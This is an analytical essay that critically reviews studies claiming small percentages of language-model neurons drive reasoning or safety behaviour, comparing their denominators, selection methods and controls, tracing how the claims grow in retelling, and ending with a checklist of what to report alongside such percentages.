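Claims about reasoning neurons are older than this dispute. *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens* (Rai and Yao, 2024) identified 113 neurons that promote words for arithmetic and logic. *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that are more active in good reasoning than in bad. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a method called AdaRAS to steer 50 neurons to correct a model's mistakes. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) proposed that reasoning depends mainly on one type of matrix in the attention blocks.

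Two well-known figures concern safety. The 5% quoted at the beginning comes from *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at less than 1% of parameters.

| Study | Unit and share | Denominator | Selection | Intervention | Controls |
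|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and Yao | 113 MLP neurons (0.03%) | 352,256 in Llama 2 7B | Words each neuron promotes, judged by GPT-4 | Noise | Random neurons |
| Tang and colleagues | 278 to 4,246 MLP neurons for each branch of maths (0.1% to 1.9%) | 229,376 in Llama 3.2 3B | Ratio of activation in good and bad reasoning | Scaling by 1.1, or zero | Random neurons; three other rankings and general tasks for scaling |
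| Dong and colleagues | 50 MLP neurons (0.03%) | 172,032 in Qwen3-1.7B | Activation difference with a change of sign | Adding a fixed amount | Random neurons |
| Shao and Wu | One type of matrix (5%) | 32.8 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-32B | Change in weights after reasoning training | Swapping or training the matrices | Other modules |
| Chen and colleagues | 20,000 MLP neurons (2.9% to 5.7%) | 352,256 to 688,128 in three models | Activation change after safety training | Patching from the safer model | Random neurons in the same layers |
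| Zhao and colleagues | Neurons, counted as parameters (under 1%) | All parameters | Importance for handling harmful requests | Training only these neurons | General abilities |

The two shares of 0.03% agree by coincidence, since the models and methods have little in common. Rai and Yao added noise to their 113 neurons, which lowered accuracy on word problems by 12.3 points, from 16.8% to 4.5%. The same noise in 113 random neurons lowered it by 5.5 points. The comparison favoured the selected neurons, because they were about twice as active on the prompts and the noise affects the output in proportion to a neuron's activation. Rai and Yao also reported that in a newer model, Llama 3 8B, slight noise in 10 to 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45.2% to under 2%, and suggested that different models may need different tests.

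Tang and colleagues found that zeroing the neurons they had selected almost eliminated the model's ability to solve maths problems, while zeroing random ones did little. But the last layer contained more of the selected neurons than any other, whereas the random neurons apparently came from all layers equally. They tested the model's general abilities after amplifying the selected neurons, but not after zeroing them. The model could therefore have lost its ability to write rather than its ability to reason.

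The 0.03% reported by Dong and colleagues is the share of neurons at which steering worked best. Steering 2,000 neurons gave lower accuracy than steering 50, but too much steering can do harm even if all 2,000 are involved in reasoning. Their largest gains, 13.0 and 13.6 percentage points, were on sets of 23 and 22 problems from the AIME maths competition, so each amounts to three more problems solved. Even if steering made no correct answers wrong, three improvements on one test would give a p-value of 0.25. The larger tests are better evidence that the method helps a little. Steering led to 8 more correct answers on 150 other AIME problems and 10 more on 1,319 grade-school problems.

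Shao and Wu studied the output projection, the matrix that converts the combined results of the attention heads into an addition to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-32B, they trained only these matrices and a few other parts, such as the embeddings. The model then solved 11 of 30 AIME problems instead of 5, as many as when they trained everything. On a science test, it gained 3.5 points, compared with 10.6 from full training. They also copied the matrices from a reasoning model into a related model with 1.5 billion parameters. This raised its AIME score from 2 to 6 out of 30, but the same swap at 7 billion parameters brought no notable improvement. Their main comparison does not include training an equal number of parameters elsewhere. The comparison shows that the output projections are an efficient place to train a model to reason, but not that reasoning takes place there.

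Chen and colleagues' 5% safety figure comes from using 20,000 neurons in every model. The share ranges from 2.9% in Gemma 7B to 5.7% in Llama 2 7B only because the models have different numbers of neurons. The researchers chose 20,000 because patching the activations of that many neurons from a safety-trained model into one without that training recovered over 90% of the safety performance.

That 90% appears to be a ratio of raw scores, which doesn't account for how safe the model was before patching. On one test, where lower scores are safer, patching moved Gemma from −8.2 to −12.6, and the safety-trained version scored −13.6. The patched score is 93% of the safety-trained score, but patching closed only 4.4 of the 5.4 points between the original and safety-trained models, or 81% of the gap.

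Random neurons from the same layers had no effect, so the selected neurons carry much of what the training changed. However, this safety training could adjust only MLP activations, so the search could not have found a safety mechanism in the attention heads, where Zhao and colleagues found most of their safety neurons. The two figures differ even with the same denominator. In Llama 2 7B, 20,000 MLP neurons have 20,000 × 3 × 4,096 = 246 million weights, or about 3.6% of the model's parameters, which is well above 1%.

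### How the claims change in retelling

Dong and colleagues begin their abstract by claiming only that a small subset of neurons shows "strong predictive correlations" with correct reasoning. *Adaras Achieves 13% LLM Reasoning Reliability Gain Via Activation Steering*, a Quantum Zeitgeist news article about the work, calls the same neurons "key to accurate reasoning". The researchers encouraged that description by putting "reasoning-critical neurons" in their title, although they tested whether steering those neurons helps, not whether the model can reason without them. The article also reports the 13% gain without mentioning that it amounts to three problems on each test.

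The safety claim changed within the research literature. In 2024, Chen and colleagues wrote that they could restore 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of neurons. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, instead refers to identifying "about 5% safety neurons", which makes the number they chose sound like a finding about how many exist. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites this work and that of Zhao and colleagues, and concludes that such studies "collectively establish" that safety relies on less than 1% of parameters. This summary omits the studies' differences in unit, location and type of intervention.

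### What to report with a percentage

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of ten models that process both images and text, uses a stricter procedure than most of these papers do. A probe narrows about a million neurons to about a thousand candidates. The researchers then replace each candidate's activation with its average on harmless requests and measure how much this lowers the model's probability of refusing a harmful one. They do the same to 300 neurons from outside the list, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the candidates, and correct for the number of tests. They also repeat the whole search to expose backup neurons.

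A full statement of a result can fit in a few sentences. For example, Han and colleagues selected 1,769 of the 1,769,472 MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-32B for each task, by attribution at the last token of the prompt. Overwriting one formal task's neurons lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points when the replacement values came from the paired prompt, 8.0 when they were means and 6.2 when they were zeros. Accuracy in other domains fell by 0.6 to 2.7 points.

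Anyone who publishes a percentage should state:

- the unit, the number of eligible components and the number selected
- the dataset, the tokens scored and the measure of the behaviour
- the ranking method and the cut-off, including any adjustment made after seeing results
- whether the set predicts the behaviour, is necessary or sufficient for it, restores it, or improves it when steered
- the replacement value, with results for at least one alternative
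- the results for several sizes of set
- the damage from random sets in the same layers, and from sets selected in the same way for another task
- the effect on unrelated tasks and on the format of the answers
- the overlap between sets from repeated searches
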